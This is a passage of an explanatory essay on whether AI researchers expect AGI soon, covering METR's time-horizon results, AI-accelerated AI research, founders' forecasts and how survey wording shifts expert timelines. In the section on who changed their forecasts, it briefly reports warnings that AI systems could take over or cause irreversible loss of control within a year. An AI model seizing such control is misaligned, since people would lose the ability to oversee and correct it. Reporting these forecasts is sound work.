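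The evidence on planning has changed a great deal. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled human. METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models had a 50% success rate on tasks that take up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour, though on an easier set of tasks. These are mostly software tasks with checkable answers, but a model can't finish a 27-hour task without some ability to plan.

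The Olympiad result weakens the claim that language models can't reason, but it doesn't refute the researchers who wanted more symbolic methods. Models can use formal reasoning programs as tools, so a successful system may already be partly symbolic. The skeptics' case is stronger on continual learning. A new employee gets better at a job over months by remembering colleagues, mistakes and exceptions to the rules. Completing a long task doesn't demonstrate that ability, and LEAP's definition requires AI to match strong professionals in every office job.

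### Limits of data and compute

Another argument is that scaling will become too expensive before it produces AGI. The supply of good human writing is limited, and each large increase in compute, the processing power needed to train and run models, takes more chips, electricity and money. Human feedback is expensive too, and AAAI called the cost of employing thousands of people to rate models' answers a major bottleneck.

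In LEAP's early forecasts, made in 2025, the median expert expected AI to use 7% of US electricity by 2030, about seven times its share at the time. Growth like that can't continue for many decades, and if AI progress depends on it, progress will slow. In *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, Landymore quotes a researcher who said the "vast investments in scaling" had always seemed misplaced.

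In 2025 there were signs that the slowdown had begun. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* pointed out that OpenAI had run into trouble building GPT-5 and had released the result as GPT-4.5, a modest improvement. It found no sign of the exponential gains of 2022 and 2023.

That evidence has not held up well. In March 2025, Todd predicted that all four drivers of progress would keep working through 2028, and found in October 2026 that they had so far. Todd's numerical forecasts for the end of 2026, which assumed that existing trends would continue, underestimated the pace of progress. METR's November figures show time horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. If one source of improvement did weaken in 2025, others more than made up for it.

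A skeptic who expects AGI in 2050 can accept all of this, because limits on money and electricity may not matter until the 2030s. The dispute is then about whether AGI arrives before the limits slow progress. Someone who thinks AGI is ten large steps away has much more reason to worry about them than someone who thinks it is one or two steps away.

### Unreliability outside tests

Skeptics also doubt that models with high test scores will work dependably. Brookings reported that GPT-4.5 made up answers about 37% of the time, compared with nearly 60% for an older model, and that OpenAI's newest reasoning systems did worse than their predecessors. The scores can also mislead. Sarma and colleagues found that leading AI benchmarks often stop being useful within two years because models reach the top scores, and that test questions have turned up in training data.

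Small failure rates compound over a long job. Suppose an AI system completes a three-hour task 80% of the time, and a project consists of ten such tasks in a row. If failures are independent and any one of them ruins the project, the system will finish only about 11% of projects. At a 99% success rate per task, it would finish about 90%. Going from 80% to 99% may be most of the difference between a useful assistant and a replacement for a professional.

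Believers can reply that reliability is improving too. When LEAP's eighth survey began in April 2026, the longest tasks any model completed 80% of the time took people about an hour and a half. On May 8, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, close to the 3.4 hours the median expert expected by the end of the year. The same experts expected models to reach eight hours by 2030, and superforecasters expected it by 2028.

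The calculation above is also too pessimistic for systems that can check their work. If a program fails a test, an agent can fix it and try again, so one mistake needn't ruin the project. This works best where errors are easy to detect, as they often are in software and mathematics, and less well for a legal strategy or a hiring decision, where nobody may notice a mistake for months. Most of the impressive results of 2026 come from work where errors are easy to detect, so they leave a good part of the skeptics' argument unrefuted.

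### Slow adoption

Even a very capable AI system takes time to change how people work. One LEAP expert, quoted by Gizmodo, wrote that "radical change in major systems just takes longer than 4-5 years". Another predicted thousands or even millions of bottlenecks, many of which would become visible only when AI sped up the work around them. For example, if AI designs a drug in an afternoon, the clinical trial may still take years.

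LEAP's tenth survey shows how much this matters to the panel. Even if AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050. That is more than double the recent rate, but far below what growth could be if machines had removed every constraint. Many forecasters also doubted that new AI-discovered treatments would soon be a key factor in reducing deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, because poverty and weak health systems keep death rates high.

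When this argument is about the date of AGI, believers can reasonably reply that slow adoption delays a technology's effects but not its invention. LEAP's definition requires a system to be on sale at a reasonable price, but doesn't require institutions such as hospitals to have reorganized around it.

Adoption could still affect when AGI arrives, because AI companies can use their own models to do AI research without waiting for the rest of the economy. Sarma and colleagues regard the extent of this use as the most relevant early sign of rapid gains. If research goes much faster, AGI could arrive while most offices are still in the early stages of adopting AI. Skeptics expect bottlenecks in research too, such as experiments that need scarce computing power.

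### How skeptics' views changed in 2026

The eighth LEAP survey repeated a question from the first, so it shows how panelists' views changed over nine months. They rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters started lower and moved further, from 7.50 to 7.89. Their most common choice for the likeliest outcome went from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026.

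Most individual changes were small, and 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. The experts were therefore paying attention to new results but didn't conclude that they had been badly wrong. The question was about impact, so the answers can't show whether anyone changed their predicted date for AGI.

Yann LeCun, a prominent skeptic, still considered large language models a dead end in 2026, and Gary Marcus, another, kept criticizing the companies that build them. In March, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argued in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. Their evidence was a survey of 4,260 researchers, only 3% of whom named existential risk as their greatest worry. But the answers date from mid-2024 and are about worries rather than timelines, so they provide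 little evidence of how many researchers doubt that advanced AI will come soon.

Other skeptics seem to have moved closer to the believers. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* claims that many of them now concede that AGI could arrive within 20 years. But 80,000 Hours takes short timelines seriously, and skeptics can concede that AGI could arrive by then without expecting it to. Someone who thinks AGI will probably take 20 years is still a skeptic by the definition used here, though they would have sounded like a believer not long ago.

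## The case that believers are numerous and growing

In the fall of 2026, several well-known forecasters shortened their timelines for advanced AI, and some founders of leading AI companies now expect AGI within about three years. Belief in short timelines seems to be spreading. It is less clear how common this belief is among AI researchers, because the groups that predict the earliest dates consist mostly of people who already took AGI seriously.

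### Researchers who want to slow down

More than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI models, Sandle reported on November 7, 2026, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.), which surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, found them divided over whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. The two surveys may have reached different kinds of researchers, so the contrast doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind.

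Researchers can also want a slowdown without expecting AGI soon. They may be worried about cyberattacks or job losses that today's models could already cause. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 may oppose a slowdown because they hope AGI will cure diseases. The survey is evidence that many researchers are worried, but it doesn't show that the majority who want a slowdown expect AGI soon.

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) has a similar limitation. In it, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". An employee who thinks their company's leaders are too optimistic could still sign that. Some signatories went further in their own comments. Shengjia Zhao, for example, wrote that frontier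 labs were "very close" to AI that surpasses the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

### Who has moved

On November 5, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, and several people changed their forecasts in response. Two weeks later, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027, because AI was speeding up research and might create a runaway loop. Superintelligence usually means AI that is better than people at nearly everything, which is a higher bar than AGI.

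*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several of the changes, including one from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in that year. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance only by 2195. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists the group's November update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones.

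The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. In 2025, Patel argued that AGI was further away than many people in the industry thought, partly because models couldn't learn on the job. That is one of the skeptics' better arguments, so Patel's new forecast is more informative than the same forecast from someone who had always expected AGI soon.

Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board in September, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him that month as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". By mid-November, he was telling Patel that AIs could take over within six to twelve months. This warning is about danger, but it makes sense only if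 very capable AI is close.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is more cautious about 2027. He puts the chance that AI will be able to take over AI research that year at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to that existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people are overreacting, but also thinks many of them should have changed their forecasts months earlier, since METR mostly confirmed what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying. If he is right, the burst of new forecasts in November was partly a late response to older evidence.

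Some senior academics are also alarmed. In September, the Centre for the Governance of AI and a Cambridge program on AI policy published a paper called *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* The Chinese news site 新浪网 reported in *AI一年进展或压缩到五周，辛顿、 Bengio等22位顶尖学者联名警告* (2026) that 22 scholars, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, were warning that such an explosion was closer than people imagined and that a year of progress might take only five weeks. But Hinton and Bengio had been warning about advanced AI for years, so their inclusion is weak evidence that the number of believers is growing.

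### Forecasts from company founders

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said. His definition of AGI is demanding: a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he has proposed, which very few people could pass, is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

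On November 25, Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg uses the term for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. It needn't match Einstein, or even the strong professionals in LEAP's definition. Legg's date is earlier than Hassabis's, but he is forecasting something easier, so the two founders may not disagree.

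In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). This forecast is specifically about AI research, and such a system might still be bad at law or medicine. Clark presumably expects later systems to improve quickly in those fields, because each one could work on its successor's weaknesses.

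These three forecasts are far earlier than the median date given by LEAP's experts. Legg's less demanding definition explains only part of the difference, because Hassabis's definition is at least as hard to meet as LEAP's.

### Two groups with short timelines

The organizers of a summit for leading people in AI safety and existential risk surveyed attendees in February 2026, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The median respondent gave 2033 as the year by which AGI was as likely as not. Half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and the latest was 2045. About 73% of respondents gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2035, but only 22% did so for 2030.

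The organizers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people do them. Those jobs include a lot of physical work. Several respondents said that this made their dates later, and one said their date would be one to three years earlier if the question covered only jobs done on a computer. The group's median of 2033 would therefore probably be a little earlier if AGI were defined by cognitive work alone.

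This group is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. The summit was about existential risk, so it attracted people who worry about it, and someone who thinks AGI is fifty years away has less reason to make a career of preventing an AI catastrophe. One critic complained that the organizers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, and estimated that the attendees represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

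The other group signed up online. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives results from the previous year's forecasting survey, which had 413 participants. Their median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2030. Here the term meant AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, so physical abilities weren't required. Anyone could take part in these surveys and compete for a place on a public leaderboard, which probably attracted people who already followed AI closely.

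The 2030 median is also nearly two years old. Of the participants, 138 responded before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, and the other 275 responded afterward. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the survey's short-term questions as those who expected it later, so their scores are no reason to trust one group over the other.

Expected dates for AGI sometimes move later, even among people unusually interested in AI. In 2020, the typical forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website where participants can update their forecasts at any time, was that AGI was 50 years away. By February 2026, 80,000 Hours reports, forecasters there gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, two years later than the date they had given a year before.

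### The argument from steady gains

Believers could still be right if one of Todd's four drivers of progress, such as larger training runs or reinforcement learning, stopped working, because the others might keep progress going. Skeptics therefore need to explain why all four would fail within the next few years.

If the 27-hour time horizon in METR's November figures keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a working month (about 167 hours) around September 2027 and a working year (about 2,000 hours) in the fall of 2028. Even if each doubling took seven months, it would reach a working year in mid-2030.

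Because growth is exponential, a believer can be wrong about the doubling time by a factor of two and still miss the date by less than two years. The bigger uncertainty is what the measurement means, because a model could reach a time horizon of one working year on METR's mostly software-based tasks and still fall well short of AGI.

### AI that does AI research

AI could also advance faster than past trends suggest. AI research is cognitive work, so a model that is good at it can help build a better model, which can help even more with the next one. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. The idea was mostly speculation for decades, but Conitzer (2026, *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*) thinks that current systems' abilities in programming, mathematics and long projects make it plausible.

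METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is the most important evidence that the process has begun. METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. If the pace exactly doubled, AI assistance alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

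If overall progress has doubled, research work may have increased by much more. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, explains that progress depends on computing power and data as well as research, and that AI assistants don't directly give a company more chips. Research also has diminishing returns because people find the easiest ideas first. If the pace of progress rose with the square root of the amount of research work, for example, doubling the pace would take four times as much work.

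The same arithmetic can also support the skeptics' case. If quadrupling the research work only doubles progress, the next doubling will take another fourfold increase, and experiments will still compete for the same chips. The feedback loop will keep accelerating progress only if better models increase the amount of useful research faster than new ideas become harder to find. One year of acceleration at one company isn't enough to show whether that will happen.

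*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects other signs that AI is contributing to AI research. Anthropic's researchers estimated that the company's Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive. People often misjudge how much a tool helps them, and there are reasons to think this estimate is too high. In a separate comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That shows how much the company now relies on AI for research, but not how much faster the research is going.

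In August 2025, experts and superforecasters gave only an 8–20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, would triple by 2029. METR's central estimate is a doubling on a different measure, so the August forecast could still prove reasonable. But a large acceleration seemed much less likely then than it does now.

### What insiders know

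Believers also give weight to the views of company leaders, because these leaders can see unreleased models. 80,000 Hours says the leaders have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though they have tended to be too optimistic. It concludes that progress will probably be slower than they expect, but perhaps by only a few years.

METR's assessment gives this argument some support because it let outsiders see evidence from inside a lab. METR found that the acceleration Anthropic had been describing was probably real. If company leaders were inventing fast progress, METR should have had trouble finding it.

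Yet familiarity with AI doesn't always produce confidence. Tech Brew (2025) reported that the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues suggested "distance lends enchantment", meaning that people further from the technology are more easily impressed by it. The researchers complained that a few powerful people, some of whom lead AI companies, were drowning out a wide range of views. The survey is a reason not to treat company leaders as spokespeople for the field, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about their own models, since most AI researchers have never used an unreleased frontier model.

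### Money and self-selection

The skeptics' point about financial incentives also applies to METR's assessment. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted the evidence METR found most useful, saying it might help competitors. METR published its findings less than two weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. The reason for the redactions may be genuine, but outsiders can't check the evidence behind the most important number in the believers' case.

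Startups have similar incentives. *AI面临失控？* (华尔街见闻, 2026) reports that Recursive Superintelligence, which is trying to build self-improving AI, has raised $650 million. Its founders would have had a harder time raising that much if they had told investors to expect results in 2050.

Believers reply that many insiders are asking for restraint, which could cost them money. If these insiders cared only about their company's share price, they would probably choose a more cheerful message. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and staff who want a slower pace. One of them, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that AI able to improve itself without human help was not far off, and that he hoped labs would slow down voluntarily until they had shared safety standards.

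That reply is reasonable but not decisive. A company that warns its product is dangerously powerful is also telling investors that it is powerful, and a slowdown that applies to everyone may suit the companies already in the lead. OpenAI still aims to build a fully automated AI researcher in less than two years. People like Pachocki seem sincere, but they could still be wrong about the timing.

Self-selection is a problem even if everyone is honest, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. Imagine a field of 10,000 researchers, of whom 2,000 are believers. If one in five believers joins a leading lab but only one in twenty skeptics does, the labs will employ 400 of each. Half of the labs' researchers will then be believers, compared with a fifth of the field. Colleagues may then reinforce one another's views, and a visitor to the labs would greatly overestimate how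 many AI researchers expect AGI soon.

Self-selection is a weaker explanation for why people change their minds after choosing their careers. Patel wasn't working at a lab when his forecast changed, and most academics don't have a large financial stake in short timelines. Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in November that academics were still somewhat more cautious than others about AI, but that they now struggled to name tasks it wouldn't be able to do soon. This is one professor's impression, and someone who can't name such a task may still doubt that AGI is near. But it suggests that the believers' arguments are having some effect outside the companies that benefit from them.

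## The case that the answer depends on who is asked and how

A third view is that there is no single balance of expert opinion to find, because survey results depend so heavily on how the question is worded and who answers it. Skeptics and believers disagree about which group is larger, but both assume that surveys can settle the matter. The main evidence for the third view is an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, in which AI researchers gave dates 69 years apart for two events that sound almost the same.

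### The 2023 survey

Grace and colleagues sought participants among people who had published in 2022 in any of six leading AI venues, five conferences and one journal. They found email addresses for 20,066 people, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The survey was the largest of AI researchers at the time.

The researchers wanted to attract people with no special interest in the subject, so the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". In a pilot, they offered some people $50 and others nothing. The people offered money responded at a much higher rate, so the researchers offered everyone $50.

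A 15% response rate could still distort the results. One reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI would be less likely to open the survey and would have answered it differently. AI Impacts replied in its *FAQ* of October 2025 that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit when they got to the questions about danger. Only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when machines would outperform people at everything, so people with a passion for the subject can't have dominated the results.

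Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. Industry researchers were 61% as common among the respondents as among the nonrespondents, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. The survey therefore underrepresents company staff and senior researchers. This would distort the forecast dates only if these groups have different expectations, and Grace and colleagues found little sign that they do. But nobody can tell from public records whether two professors with similar careers and different opinions were equally likely to reply.

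The 2023 survey's forecasts are now out of date. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" a year later, and in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one. Todd scored forecasts in October 2026 and found that AI experts had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. The 2023 survey is still very useful for studying the effects of wording, because Grace and colleagues randomly assigned people different versions of their questions.

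### How the answers become one date

Each participant gave three forecasts for an event, each pairing a number of years with a probability. Half received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the number of years. The other half received three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and supplied the probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, showing how the probability rises over time, then averaged the curves. The headline date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%.

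They couldn't sensibly average the years themselves, because some people had answered "never", which went into the data as 100 million years.

An average curve doesn't show how many people think AGI is likely by a given year and how many think it's unlikely. Suppose one researcher sees a 90% chance of AGI by 2047 and another sees a 10% chance. Their average is 50%, although neither thinks the odds are even.

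### Two questions that seem to have one answer

In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some participants received a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others received a question about full automation of labor, the point at which machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The two definitions are worded very similarly.

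The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 but a 50% chance of full automation of labor only by 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, even though full automation should be possible as soon as HLMI exists, or very soon afterward. An occupation is made up of tasks, and if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would be left.

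Suppose that expecting advanced AI soon means giving it at least even odds by 2050. AI researchers' combined forecast meets that threshold on the HLMI question, where it reaches even odds in 2047, but not on the question about labor, where it reaches them in 2116. Accurate news reports of the two results would therefore give readers opposite ideas of what AI researchers believe.

The form of the question also affects the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the answers participants had typed in. The table gives the medians, with numbers of years converted to dates.

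| Event | What participants supplied | Median answer | Even odds by 2050? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | The year for a 50% chance | 2043 | Yes |
| HLMI | The chance by a given year | 30% by 2043, 50% by 2063 | Probably not |
| Full automation of labor | The year for a 50% chance | 2093 | No |
| Full automation of labor | The chance by a given year | 2% by 2043, 10% by 2073 | No |

Even for HLMI alone, the typical researcher expects it soon when asked for a year but probably doesn't when asked for a probability. The averaged curves reach a 50% chance in 17 years when researchers are asked for a year, and in 34 years when they are asked for a probability. Grace and colleagues also found later forecasts among people asked for probabilities in 2016 and 2022.

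However, 2050 is a loose cutoff for "soon", because it was still 27 years away at the time of the survey. If expecting advanced AI soon means giving it at least even odds within ten years, the typical respondent did not expect it on any of the four versions. The median chance of HLMI by 2033 was 10%, and the median chance of full automation of labor by then was zero. Some respondents may have expected AGI sooner than HLMI, because AGI covers only cognitive work and HLMI also includes physical work. Still, the survey is much stronger evidence that wording decides the result when the cutoff is 2050 than when it is even odds within ten years.

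### Why the dates are so far apart

The two dates were more than sixty years apart in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so the gap isn't a fluke of one sample. Grace and colleagues don't know why it is so large, but they suggest several explanations.

One possible explanation is that people don't think of an occupation as a bundle of tasks. A nurse's job might seem to involve trust or responsibility that no list of tasks would include, even though the definition excluded any advantage that comes simply from being human. Respondents may also have been thinking of adoption, despite the words "Think feasibility, not adoption" in the instructions for both questions. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If professional analysts can read the question that way, a researcher hurrying through a survey could too.

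Another possible explanation is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for full automation of labor, participants gave dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Many chose jobs in computing and mathematics, which are close to their own, or in science or healthcare. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate is likely to give a later date than someone thinking about tasks in general. This seems plausible, but the data can't confirm it, because everyone who answered the question about labor had answered the others first.

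The HLMI question also included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. The labor question didn't, so participants who answered it could allow for a world war or an economic collapse. This difference probably explains only a small part of the gap, unless AI researchers think such a disaster is quite likely.

The earlier date gets some support from a question Grace and colleagues asked about how far people's own areas of AI had come toward human-level performance since they started working in them. At the same pace, the median area would reach that level in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years forecast for HLMI than to the 93 years forecast for full automation of labor. But an area such as speech recognition could reach human level long before machines could do everything, so the result doesn't settle which forecast better reflects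 what researchers think.

### Which number people hear

Most readers see only one of the two dates. Adamczewski checked 20 works that cited the survey and found seven that gave a date for either event. Six gave only the date for HLMI, one gave both, and none gave only the date for full automation of labor. The sample is small, but anyone who relied on those works would probably think AI researchers had settled on the 2040s.

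Adamczewski treats the two questions as different ways of asking the same thing and gives them equal weight, which produces a combined median of 2073. This prevents anyone from picking whichever date they prefer, but the result depends on choices that someone else could reasonably make differently. For instance, Adamczewski took the median of the individual curves rather than the mean, and had "very low" confidence that this was an improvement.

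The combined date also hides a lot of disagreement. For automation by 2048, the middle half of the forecasts ranged from a 1% to a 60% chance. For full automation of labor by 2080 or 2100, forecasts fell into two large clusters, one near zero and the other near certainty, so a median between them may reflect hardly anyone's view.

Researchers don't seem fully aware of how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked participants how much their views on HLMI timing differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot". Yet among those who gave a year by which they thought HLMI had even odds of arriving, the middle 70% of answers ran from 2030 to 2073.

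Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than say that experts disagree. This is the most extreme form of the third view. It fits people who have never thought about when machines could do every job and make up a number when asked. People who have argued about timelines for years would probably notice if their two answers contradicted each other, so it fits them less well.

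### The share of a panel or the chance of an event

The wording of a question can also mislead the people who report the answers. LEAP asked its panelists about slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the 23% result for rapid progress as a probability, but panelists had estimated "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match for events.

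*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (Bouchard, 2025) compares the panel's answers to forecasts of vote share in an election. A candidate who is forecast to get 55% of the vote might have a 70% or 90% chance of winning. In the same way, a panelist could be almost certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. Another panelist might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody does. Both could answer 23%, though they expect very different things.

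Connacher Murphy, who helped write the institute's report, defended the question in reply to Bouchard. Nobody can objectively measure which of three long descriptions best fits the world in 2030, but the institute can count how many panelists choose each one and reward those who predict the counts well. Murphy agreed that the report should mention the "best matching" wording but still thought the results could be presented as probabilities.

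A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* confirms that in December 2025 the institute corrected its report and its announcement of the panel.

Bouchard also complained that the slow scenario already included a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee in some homes. Someone who expected AI to stagnate had no scenario that matched their view, and the descriptions might have made fast progress seem normal. Murphy replied that such a person could still choose the slow scenario as the closest match, and that some panelists thought the world had already reached it. The software part looks much less ambitious after METR's November results. The possible bias is still a fair concern, and the only good way to measure it would be to give some panelists a different set of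 scenarios.

The dispute doesn't undermine LEAP's later forecast for AGI, because panelists gave probabilities directly for that question.

### Five percent or one in 15 million

The largest wording effect comes from a Forecasting Research Institute study published in 2023. When people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, their median answer was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing the odds of some rare events, the median was 1 in 15 million. Bouchard, who cited the result against LEAP, points out that the first number is 750,000 times the second.

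However, Grace and colleagues mention that these people were college graduates from the general public, not AI experts. The two versions also differed in more than their format. According to AI Impacts, people who answered "1 in X" saw examples such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. These examples may have encouraged them to give long odds too, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from the format.

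The result matters to AI Impacts because the AI researchers in its own survey also gave a median of 5%. AI Impacts doubts that they meant a tiny chance, because anyone who thought the chance was one in a million and wanted to type a whole number would presumably have typed 0 or 1. It also isn't obvious that "1 in X" answers are more accurate, since people may be no better at imagining one in 15 million than 5%.

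This study has little bearing on timelines, because a forecaster choosing the year by which advanced AI has even odds of arriving doesn't have to distinguish a small chance from a tiny one. It is more relevant to how many experts see AI as dangerous, since that number may depend on whether the survey asks for percentages.

### Differences between groups of researchers

If opinion depended mainly on who was answering, different kinds of researchers should give very different dates. The clearest difference in the 2023 survey is regional. People who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, and in all three surveys they expected it significantly sooner than people who had studied in North America. Place of study doesn't show where they work now, and "Asia" covers many countries, so this isn't evidence about any one government or AI industry. But people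 at a conference that attracted more graduates of Asian universities would probably have given earlier dates overall.

Grace and colleagues found that the dates experts predicted did not differ significantly by seniority, whether seniority was measured by citations or by years in the field. But each group they compared had only about 35 to 65 people, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

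The survey doesn't report separate dates for academia and industry. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about whether high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be good for humanity. Their median probability of an extremely good outcome was 12.75%, compared with 10% among academics, and both groups gave 5% to an extremely bad one. Few of these industry researchers are likely to have worked on the most advanced models, so the result is a poor guide to opinion at the leading labs.

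The survey provides less evidence on subfields. The closest proxy is where people published, since some of the six venues cover a wider range of AI than others. Forecasts from people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two machine learning conferences in the 2022 survey, differed from the rest by about three months for HLMI and six years for full automation of labor. LEAP's early surveys also found small differences between fields.

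Among these researchers, wording seems to affect forecasts more than background does. The largest reported difference between groups is 11 years, while changing the form of the HLMI question moved the date by 17 years and asking about occupations instead of tasks moved it by 69. This comparison covers only the published researchers reached by the 2023 survey, not the wider community in the AAAI survey or the heads of AI companies.

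### What a repeated question can show

The best reply to the third view is that a biased measurement can still detect change. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high will still show whether someone is losing weight. If the wording of a question always leads people to give dates that are too late, asking it again in the same words will still show whether they now expect AGI sooner.

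AI Impacts kept its questions almost identical so that it could compare answers across surveys. Between 2022 and 2023, the combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2060 to 2047, and the one for full automation of labor from 2164 to 2116. Respondents disagreed enormously about the dates, but the average moved earlier whichever way AI Impacts asked. Predictions also moved earlier for 21 of the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys. The 2023 survey covered six venues instead of two, but respondents from the original two had very similar opinions to the full group, so the change of sample probably doesn't explain the shift.

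Forecasts for different questions haven't always moved in the same direction. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the date for full automation of labor moved 26 years later. Of the 18 narrower tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys. Someone who saw the results for only one of these questions in 2022 could have misjudged the general trend.

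Even small changes in wording can make survey results hard to compare. In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts warned that much of the data from another team's 2019 survey wasn't directly comparable with its own because that team had changed many questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

Sarma and colleagues conclude that the move toward earlier dates is robust because it appears in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, and under several definitions of AGI. The precise dates are much less reliable. These methods aren't completely independent, since survey respondents and market traders read the same news about AI. But they don't share the same wording, so the wording of one question can't explain why they all moved in the same direction.

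LEAP is better suited to measuring change than the AI Impacts surveys because it surveys the same people repeatedly. Its experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact higher in 2026 than in 2025, and the increase can't be explained by new wording or new panelists.

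## What a dialogue's participants can show about wider opinion

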